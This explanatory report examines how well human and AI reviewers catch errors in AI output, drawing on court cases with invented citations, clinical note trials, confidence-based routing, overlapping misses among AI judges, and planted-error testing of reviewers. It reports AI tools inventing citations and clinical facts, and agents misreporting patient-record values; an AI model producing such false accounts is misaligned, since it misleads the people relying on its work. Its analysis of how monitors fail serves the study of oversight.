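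Automated review involves little waiting. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the median wait for the first AI review of an AI-written change on GitHub, a code-hosting site, was one to five minutes.

### Why checking takes so much effort

Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the demands of reviewing AI output the "verification burden". She divides it into three parts in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation.

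- **Mental effort.** People usually know when something they are writing is good enough, but it is much less obvious when to stop checking. The reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.
- **Time.** Finding an error doesn't finish the job, because the reviewer then has to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work it needed.
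- **Motivation.** Writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. If the system is usually right, people may gradually become less vigilant.

A reviewer can use Lijo's formula to decide when to stop checking only if they know the model's error rate and how long errors take to find. Few reviewers know either. Feigh argues that employers who hold staff responsible for AI-assisted work should give them the time, training and authority to check it, and should judge AI by the total cost of trustworthy work instead of by how fast it produces a first draft.

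### When review is worth the time

It would be easy to conclude from these timings that review only slows throughput. That would be true if review removed no errors. If it does remove some, the answer depends on what an escaped error costs, and Lijo's break-even cost makes the comparison simple. Lijo uses it to compare work done with AI and without, but it works equally well for comparing AI with and without a reviewer:

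*break-even cost of an escaped error* = *extra minutes per output* / *errors removed per output*

In the invented clinic, the model is right 90% of the time, and the doctors raise this to 94.05%. If review takes 2 minutes per draft, including corrections, the doctors spend 2,000 minutes on every 1,000 drafts and remove 40.5 errors. Review therefore breaks even on time if each error removed would otherwise have taken about 49 minutes to deal with.

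| Cost of each escaped error | Total cost per 1,000 drafts, no review | Total cost per 1,000 drafts, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2,000 minutes | 3,190 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 6,000 minutes | 5,570 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 60,000 minutes | 37,700 minutes |

This review is worth the doctors' time if a wrong reply often leads to an extra appointment or a fall, but not if it usually leads to a short phone call. When the clinic's staff deal with the consequences, review that passes the break-even test also increases throughput, because it prevents more work than it creates. When patients or another hospital deal with them, the clinic only sees its doctors getting through fewer messages.

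If the same doctors worked equally well with a model that is right 98% of the time, they would remove only about 4 errors per 1,000 drafts, and the break-even point would rise to about 8 hours.

Review can also make patients wait. If a review queue delayed each reply by two hours, and the clinic counted 100 minutes of a patient's waiting as one minute of a doctor's work, the delay would add the equivalent of 1,200 minutes of a doctor's work per 1,000 drafts. At the 90% clinic, this would raise the break-even point from 49 to 79 minutes. Delay would matter far more for urgent messages.

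Speed can be misleading without error rates, as Lijo's calculation from a published experiment shows. Researchers gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% got it right. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per person but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 people, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

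Few organisations have the numbers for this calculation. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise as human review declined. This might suggest that the missing reviews would have caught little, but developers only undo a change after someone notices a problem, so the measure misses defects nobody has found yet.

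## What passes review in systems in use

Some errors that pass review are found later, usually by someone outside the organisation. Courts keep the best public record of these errors, because a judge who finds an invented citation in a filing often explains in a written order how it got there.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these orders in a database. Robert (2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly numbers fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had earlier written that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

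Part of the fall may only reflect delays in finding cases. *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, 879 more than about six months earlier. At the quarterly rates above, only about 700 of the added cases would date from that period. The rest were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

The total is also a poor measure of human review because, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Lawyers don't always check either. FindLaw describes a case in which a judge ruled against five lawyers over AI-generated citations that none of them had checked. One has to read individual judgments to find out what reviewers did.

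### Five invented citations in Alabama

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) is unusually detailed. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 it filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT, four in the first motion and one in the second. Three lawyers told the court what they had checked:

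| Lawyer | Role | What he checked |
|---|---|---|
| William Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Grammar and typing errors in his supervisor's additions |
| Matthew Reeves | Supervisor who added the citations | Didn't look the citations up |
| William Lunsford | Head of the practice group | Didn't read the first motion, and scanned the second for its facts and headings |

Lunsford replied within about 15 minutes of receiving the second motion, which was about 20 pages long, and asked for no changes. He told the court that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer. Cranford said he didn't usually check citations that his supervisors added. Both men relied on Reeves to have done the checking. In the earlier arithmetic, a second reviewer works as hard as the first but may still miss the same errors. Here the extra reviewers also worked less hard because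 someone senior had already been through the text.

Each motion had four lawyers' names on it, including that of a colleague who had not helped write or review it. Lunsford's name was also on the first motion, which he hadn't read, so fewer lawyers reviewed each motion than were named on it.

Since June 2023 the firm had required lawyers to get written permission before using tools like ChatGPT for research, and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Lunsford, who would have had to give that permission, said nobody had ever asked him. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers and removed them from the case.

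The same case contains one of the better records of review working. The prisoner's lawyers looked up the citations and reported all five false ones eight days after the first motion. Butler Snow then paid another firm to audit its lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones, so the prisoner's lawyers had apparently caught every one. They had a strong motive to find mistakes, and looking up a citation shows fairly clearly whether it is false.

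Most organisations don't have an opponent reading their work, and even opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations. The ABA Journal reports that a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations, which turned out not to exist.

### A citation check that failed

Nobody at Butler Snow looked up the citations before filing, whereas Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, reviewed an emergency motion but missed the errors in it. The firm explained this to a bankruptcy judge nine days after filing the motion, in a letter titled *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026).

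The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm said the lawyers who prepared the motion didn't follow its AI policy. Its general review of citations then missed both the AI-generated errors and others that people seem to have made. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problems. The motion was urgent, which may have left little time for checking, but the firm didn't offer that as an excuse or say how long the review took.

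Sullivan & Cromwell corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion. The corrections range from capital letters and page numbers to misquoted court opinions, and the letter doesn't separate the AI's errors from people's. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found no AI errors, but it listed ordinary mistakes in five more documents. An organisation therefore needs to know how many errors get through review in work done without AI before it attributes all the errors in reviewed AI work to the AI.

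### A consultancy report corrected twice

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report on the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Fortune (2025) reports that a researcher named Rudge became suspicious when the report credited a Sydney law professor with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the department, forwarded a journalist's list of errors to Deloitte. *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025) shows that the report cited this invented book on five pages. The report also cited a second invented book, an article that didn't appear to exist, and a real article under the wrong title.

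Deloitte's first explanation is in the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), dated 2 September. Just before delivering the report, staff used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format the citations. These may have looked like clerical tasks that needed little checking. Deloitte said it had trained the team to compare all AI output with the source material, and that the team's review had corrected some errors but missed others.

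Six weeks later, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and wrote that appropriate review and oversight processes "were not followed". The two letters support different conclusions. If the team did the review properly, then a proper review can miss five references to a book that doesn't exist. If the team cut corners, the case shows a compliance failure and is weak evidence of how well a proper review works. Both letters could be accurate if a review took place but fell short of the firm's rules. Deloitte didn't say how many errors the first review had corrected, so nobody outside the firm can calculate what share it caught.

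A second review, under Deloitte's chief risk officer, led to a corrected report on 26 September. Another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The second reviewers knew the report contained errors and still seem to have left some in, although the later corrections may have had nothing to do with AI. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

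Other published reports have failed in ways that show even less about the reviewer. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). KPMG withdrew the report. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG said it expected staff to validate content through human oversight. GPTZero's investigator suspected that nobody had double-checked anything, which is plausible given the number of inaccurate citations.

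South Africa's government withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be invented, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. This case is hard to interpret because a careful reviewer might have removed 30 invented citations and missed six, or the AI might have invented only six and nobody checked.

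### Doctors reviewing AI notes

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial at Gold Coast Hospital in Australia. Software listened to outpatient appointments and drafted notes, which clinicians checked before adding them to patients' records. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 47% said they had seen the software invent or misstate something, including drug allergies, medications, blood pressure readings and smoking status. A fifth of those, or about four people, said it happened frequently.

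The survey's 47% is compatible with clinicians noticing inventions in only a small share of notes, and should not be read as an error rate. The 100 clinicians in the trial used the software for 7,499 appointments, or about 75 each. If a clinician noticed an invention in 1 note in 100, the chance of noticing at least one in 75 notes would be 53%. This is only a rough guide because use was very uneven.

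The survey also can't separate how often the software invents things from how often clinicians notice. Clinicians would notice inventions in 1 note in 100 if the software put them in 1 note in 100 and clinicians caught them all, or if it put them in 10 notes in 100 and clinicians caught a tenth. The first case would be fairly safe, but in the second, 9 notes in 100 would go into patients' records with an invention in them.

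Two doctors' comments in the interviews suggest why the catch rate might be low. One worried that colleagues would stop checking once they got used to the software, because busy doctors "don't check things". The other had been given a long passage about something that may or may not have come up in the appointment, and admitted to "just trusting what it wrote down" when they couldn't remember. Without a transcript or recording, a doctor reviewing a note of a conversation can only compare it with their memory.

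Memon and colleagues also compared 21 raw notes with the final versions. On average, clinicians kept 58% of the AI's text word for word. Many of their changes added things nobody had said aloud, so the amount of changed text doesn't show how many errors they corrected. In one example, the software's plan was to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line and added that the patient should continue a daily preventive dose until surgery. Clinicians also said they copied in medical history from earlier records.

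The hospital came close to measuring its catch rate. Before the trial, a senior clinician checked 18 raw notes against transcripts and scored them 4.83 out of 5 on average for freedom from invented content. Checking both the raw and final versions of the same notes this way would have shown how much invented content the clinicians removed. The trial in the children's emergency department did compare drafts with final documents, so Yesil could report how many errors doctors missed.

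### What workers say about oversight

Surveys of office workers provide less direct evidence about errors. Connext Global, an outsourcing company, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports that 17% thought AI could run with minimal human involvement, while 70% wanted either light review or dedicated oversight. According to HR Dive, nearly half said correcting AI output takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it takes longer.

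These answers record what people believe. Someone who wants oversight may not be good at it, and nobody can report an error they didn't notice. Estimates of time are also unreliable. The developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A company that supplies staff also has an interest in reporting demand for human oversight.

In *Checking, checking*, Sandle (2026) uses survey findings to warn organisations not to treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. The court cases are better evidence for this than an opinion survey, because they document checks that people were supposed to make and didn't.

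### Why failures don't give a failure rate

Suppose two law firms each file five invented citations in a year. At the first firm, AI produced 500 and reviewers caught 495, or 99%. At the second, AI produced 10 and reviewers caught 5, or 50%. The public record would not show this difference, because a lawyer who deletes an invented citation before filing usually leaves no trace outside the firm. Nobody publishes how many AI-assisted filings contain no mistakes, either.

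The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. An invented citation is easy to prove, and opposing lawyers are paid to attack court filings. Hicks describes AI mistakes that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Such an argument may never lead to a court order, because the other side has no reason to complain about it. The fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts could therefore mean that AI makes fewer mistakes of every kind, or only fewer that people can catch by looking up a citation.

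These cases also cannot show whether review makes outcomes more consistent. In each one, the AI produced the work once and people reviewed it once. On a second try, the AI might have produced different citations, or a reviewer might have read more carefully.

### Records that would give a catch rate

An organisation can estimate its own catch rate if it keeps every raw output and every final version, along with the reviewer's name, the time spent and the reason for each change. It then needs someone to recheck a random sample of the outputs that passed review.

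Suppose the clinic reviews 10,000 drafts in a month and its doctors correct errors in 500 of them. An independent doctor then rechecks 400 randomly chosen replies that have gone out and finds errors in 12, or 3%. That suggests about 300 escaped errors in the whole month, so the catch rate is

500 / (500 + 300) = 62.5%

Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of faulty replies is wide, from 1.7% to 5.2%, which puts the catch rate anywhere from 49% to 74%. The calculation assumes that the 500 corrections fixed real errors, so the clinic has to record the reason for each edit, not just the number of edits. The clinic also needs the raw drafts to exclude errors that the doctors introduced.

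The independent doctor will miss some errors too. To allow for this, the clinic can have a second doctor recheck the same 400 replies separately, and apply a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose the second doctor finds 10 faulty replies, including 8 of the 12 that the first doctor found. Since the second doctor caught two thirds of the first doctor's 12, the 10 are probably about two thirds of the total. That makes about 15 faulty replies in the sample and 375 in the month, and lowers the estimated catch rate to 57%.

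This method assumes that the two doctors miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true catch rate will be even lower.

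## Which ways of organising review catch more errors

A clinic that has estimated its catch rate can try to raise it. Asking doctors to judge a message before seeing the AI's draft has had mixed results. The clinic could instead show doctors evidence beside each draft, send them only the doubtful drafts, add more checkers, or plant errors to test the reviewers.

### Evidence beside the output

The best test of evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where the reviewers checked court filings, not AI drafts. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. Court staff first check over a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted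 and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them.

The team then built an assistant that marks whether each requirement is met and shows the passages that support its answer. A language model first picks out quotes and tables from the filings. Software then searches the original documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation from the rest. The software check should keep invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but the model can still misread a real passage.

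Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and randomly chose which of them had the assistant. Average accuracy across requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant (about 94%, against 88%), and review took 25.9% less time. The time saving was statistically significant on five requirements, where it ranged from 24% to 34%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the students caught more defects or raised fewer false alarms. The answer in the table is calculated from the published results for the five requirements that some filings failed.

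| | Unaided | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% (67 of 89) | 84% (75 of 89) |
| False-alarm rate | 14% (128 of 931) | 8% (70 of 931) |

Both rates improved, so the assistant did more than change how readily the students objected. Most of the gain came from false alarms, which fell by 58, while catches rose by 8. Six of those 8 catches concerned one requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it originally claimed.

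The students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for court staff who have four minutes.

### Help that misleads reviewers

The court assistant showed its verdict together with its evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested verdicts and evidence separately. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work. The table covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

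| What raters saw | Raters right when the fact-checker was right | Raters right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |

The evidence was the only form of help that benefited raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It raised the average rater's accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, while no other form of help produced a significant gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

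Raters also relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict and confidence without evidence. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored them.

Evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate in that round. An organisation may therefore need to retest its review screen as its staff become more skilled.

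Reviewers who have to gather their own evidence may gather the wrong kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

### Sending only doubtful outputs to a person

Routing saves reviewers' time by sending them only some outputs. Usually, software gives each output a confidence score and sends a person everything below a threshold. The score may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or may come from agreement among repeated samples. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the score.

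This second method uses nondeterminism as a warning sign. If the clinic runs its model 50 times for the dizzy patient and gets 28 drafts with advice to come in and 22 with advice to wait, a doctor should look at the message. A clinic that fixed the model's random seed would get the same draft 50 times and lose the warning.

Routing limits what even an excellent reviewer can do:

*share of errors caught* = *share of errors sent to the reviewer* × *reviewer's catch rate on those errors*

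When only low-confidence outputs go to review, errors made with high confidence never reach the reviewer. If all 50 runs produce the same wrong advice to stop the tablet, agreement is perfect and the patient receives the advice unchecked. Models often get the same question wrong every time, as the figures on repeated runs showed.

Jain and colleagues had people review 280 of 1,918 sentences, those on which at most 62% of the AI's runs agreed. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters were shown evidence on the screen, their majority vote was right on 84.5%, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this second gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again, and overall accuracy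 in the last round reached 90.3% with unaided raters.

By these figures, the 280 sentences contained a little under half of the AI's errors. Even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

### How the set-up changes what reviewers see

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) shows that a small change to a system can alter which cases reach a person. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the prompt and output format. The versions matched human coders about equally often, on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But if every output scoring below 0.99 had gone to a person, that person would have reviewed 0.9% of outputs under one version and 41.0% under another.

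The version that flagged only 0.9% of outputs for human review told the model to reason before answering. The scoring software read the model's probabilities at one chosen token, and when the model reasoned first, that token could come before the final answer. The score may therefore not have measured confidence in the answer. An organisation that changed its prompt this way could eliminate almost all of its human review without any change in its accuracy figures. No people reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment shows only which outputs reviewers would have seen.

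Reviewing only the questions on which the eight versions disagreed would also have missed errors. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those labels may not be errors, because a question can fit two topics. Repeating one version unchanged would have flagged even fewer questions. Only 65 changed label across five runs, while that version disagreed with the human coders on about 365.

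Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had more success with routing, but sent doubtful cases to a stronger AI rather than a person. JEV is a cheap AI judge that picks the better of two answers and gives a probability for its choice. When that probability was below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair.

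The table compares how well these rules find errors. Yorke's "errors" are disagreements with the human coders. The error shares in the first four rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Rule for sending an output on | Outputs sent | Share of all errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: 62% of runs or fewer agree | 15% | 47% |
| Yorke: score below 0.99, standard prompt | 36% | 65% |
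| Yorke: score below 0.99, model reasons first | 0.9% | 2% |
| Yorke: the eight versions disagree | 24% | 48% |
| Li and colleagues: confidence below 0.9 | 31.5% | 85% |

A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors they saw would catch 51% of all errors under the last rule and 28% under the first. The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show which rules work better in general.

JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to whether it was right when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Its confidence was useless when it judged whether general prose contained invented facts without a reference text to compare it with, because it was right little more often than chance but had an average confidence of 0.91. Much of what organisations ask AI to write is prose of this kind.

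Routing also makes reviewers' workload hard to predict. With the same 0.9 threshold, JEV sent reviewers 25% of pairs from one benchmark and 65% from a harder one. On two new sets of questions, with each threshold set from 100 labelled examples, it sent them 74%. A system's accuracy doesn't reliably predict this workload either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

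Routing may improve consistency more than accuracy. Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in 1,850 pairs, and JEV changed its verdict on 95, although the order should make no difference. Its confidence was below 0.9 in 92 of those cases, so the rule would have referred nearly all of the unstable verdicts. Final results would become more consistent only if whoever decided the referred cases was consistent.

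These gains are not guaranteed with human reviewers. Shi and colleagues' routing rules, described earlier, did slightly worse on average than the person or the model alone.

### More checkers, and the errors they share

An organisation that adds a checker needs to know whether it catches errors the others miss. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit that a hospital could run before adopting a language model for diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose a set of past cases without AI, the model diagnoses the same cases, and the hospital counts how often each is wrong. Their example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases:

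| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. The clinicians are also wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independent errors would produce. Few hospitals could show that a model meets this limit. Even if the errors were independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases would show that the model meets it, rising to 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

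Checkers can also lose their independence when they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from the diagnosis trial in *From Tool to Teammate*. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. An AI that checks a doctor's work should therefore probably make its own diagnosis before it sees the doctor's.

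Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much AI judges overlap. Ghafouri took 416 records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated patient-record system and planted one error in each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six AI judges then assessed the faulty records and the correct originals.

The main measure was discrimination, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six combined scored only about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote caught 87% of the planted errors. If the judges' misses had been independent, the vote would have caught at least about 95%.

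Majority voting caught fewer errors of one kind, those where the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. The average judge caught 49% of these, but the majority vote caught only 35%.

Adding a different kind of checker worked much better. A set of fixed rules alone caught 71% of the errors, including every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong clinical codes. The rules and the judges' majority together caught 97%. This comparison can't show how many false alarms the rules would add in practice, because Ghafouri had used the same rules to choose the correct records.

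Showing judges better evidence also helped far more than adding judges. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. Under one set of instructions, judges who saw every step and the data the agent had received flagged about 6% of the correct records and scored 0.75 on average. Adding the agent's own reasoning made misreported values harder to catch, much as an AI's reasoning misled Jain and colleagues' raters.

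The judges gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time when Ghafouri asked them again. But if 1% of an agent's work contained an error, three quarters of the strongest judge's warnings would be false alarms, which would be a problem for anyone who had to follow them up.

The overlap between AI checkers varies by task. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which models caught surprisingly different errors out of 100 planted in research papers. The test didn't count false alarms. People and models may overlap less than models do with each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases that found this, and Shi and colleagues saw the same in their data.

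### Planted errors as a working practice

Airports have long tested their reviewers, the baggage screeners, with planted threats. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of a small share of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. The screener immediately learns whether a suspected weapon was planted and, if it was, has to inspect the bag again without the added picture. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) lists three purposes for the practice: making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback, and measuring their catch rate.

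There is good evidence that planting test images among real ones measures screeners' catch rate. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who caught more planted weapons were also better at catching real ones that testers tried to smuggle past them.

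Measuring one screener's performance reliably takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in performance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 planted images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390.

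The airport planted weapons in 2.9% of images. If a clinic planted errors in drafts at the same rate, a doctor would have to review about 3,400 drafts to see 100 planted errors. A clinic that only wanted its overall catch rate could pool its doctors' results and get an answer much sooner.

The evidence that planted errors keep reviewers alert is less direct. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated surveillance task described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), watchers missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. But all the screeners in Buser and colleagues' data saw planted weapons, so the data can't show how much worse they would have done without planted weapons.

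More frequent targets also don't necessarily make people better at telling a threat from a harmless object. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) varied how often targets appeared and found that screeners' ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same, but they flagged bags more readily when targets were more common. A clinic that planted errors should therefore expect more false alarms along with more catches.

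The pace of work may matter more than breaks. In the same thesis, Buser reports that screeners in the laboratory kept up their performance for an hour with or without a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. In a four-month study at an airport, the catch rate fell during a session only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute.

Planted errors can also be too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 screeners spotted weapons more easily when they were at an odd angle to the rest of the bag. Without that clue, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

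The distortion could be much larger with AI outputs. A gun planted in a bag looks like any other gun, but an error that a person invents may look nothing like the errors a language model makes. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the models found them immediately. Making harder ones required deleting text from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. A clinic could partly avoid this by planting real errors that its own model had made, though it could only reuse the ones somebody eventually noticed.

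Planting errors to test the people who review AI work is still mostly a proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI developers should plant flaws in their agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It compares this to the undisclosed test samples that medical laboratories must process alongside real ones. By its figures, less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the reviewers would miss most of the risk.

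*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they override the system with how often it is known to be wrong. This comparison can reveal reviewers who approve everything without really checking it.

A clinic that tried this would need software that restores the real draft after each test, even if the doctor approves the planted one, so that no patient receives the planted draft. The clinic should also plant drafts known to be correct, because it can't measure false alarms with planted errors alone. It could measure how consistently doctors treat the same error by sending the same faulty draft to several doctors, or to one doctor again months later.
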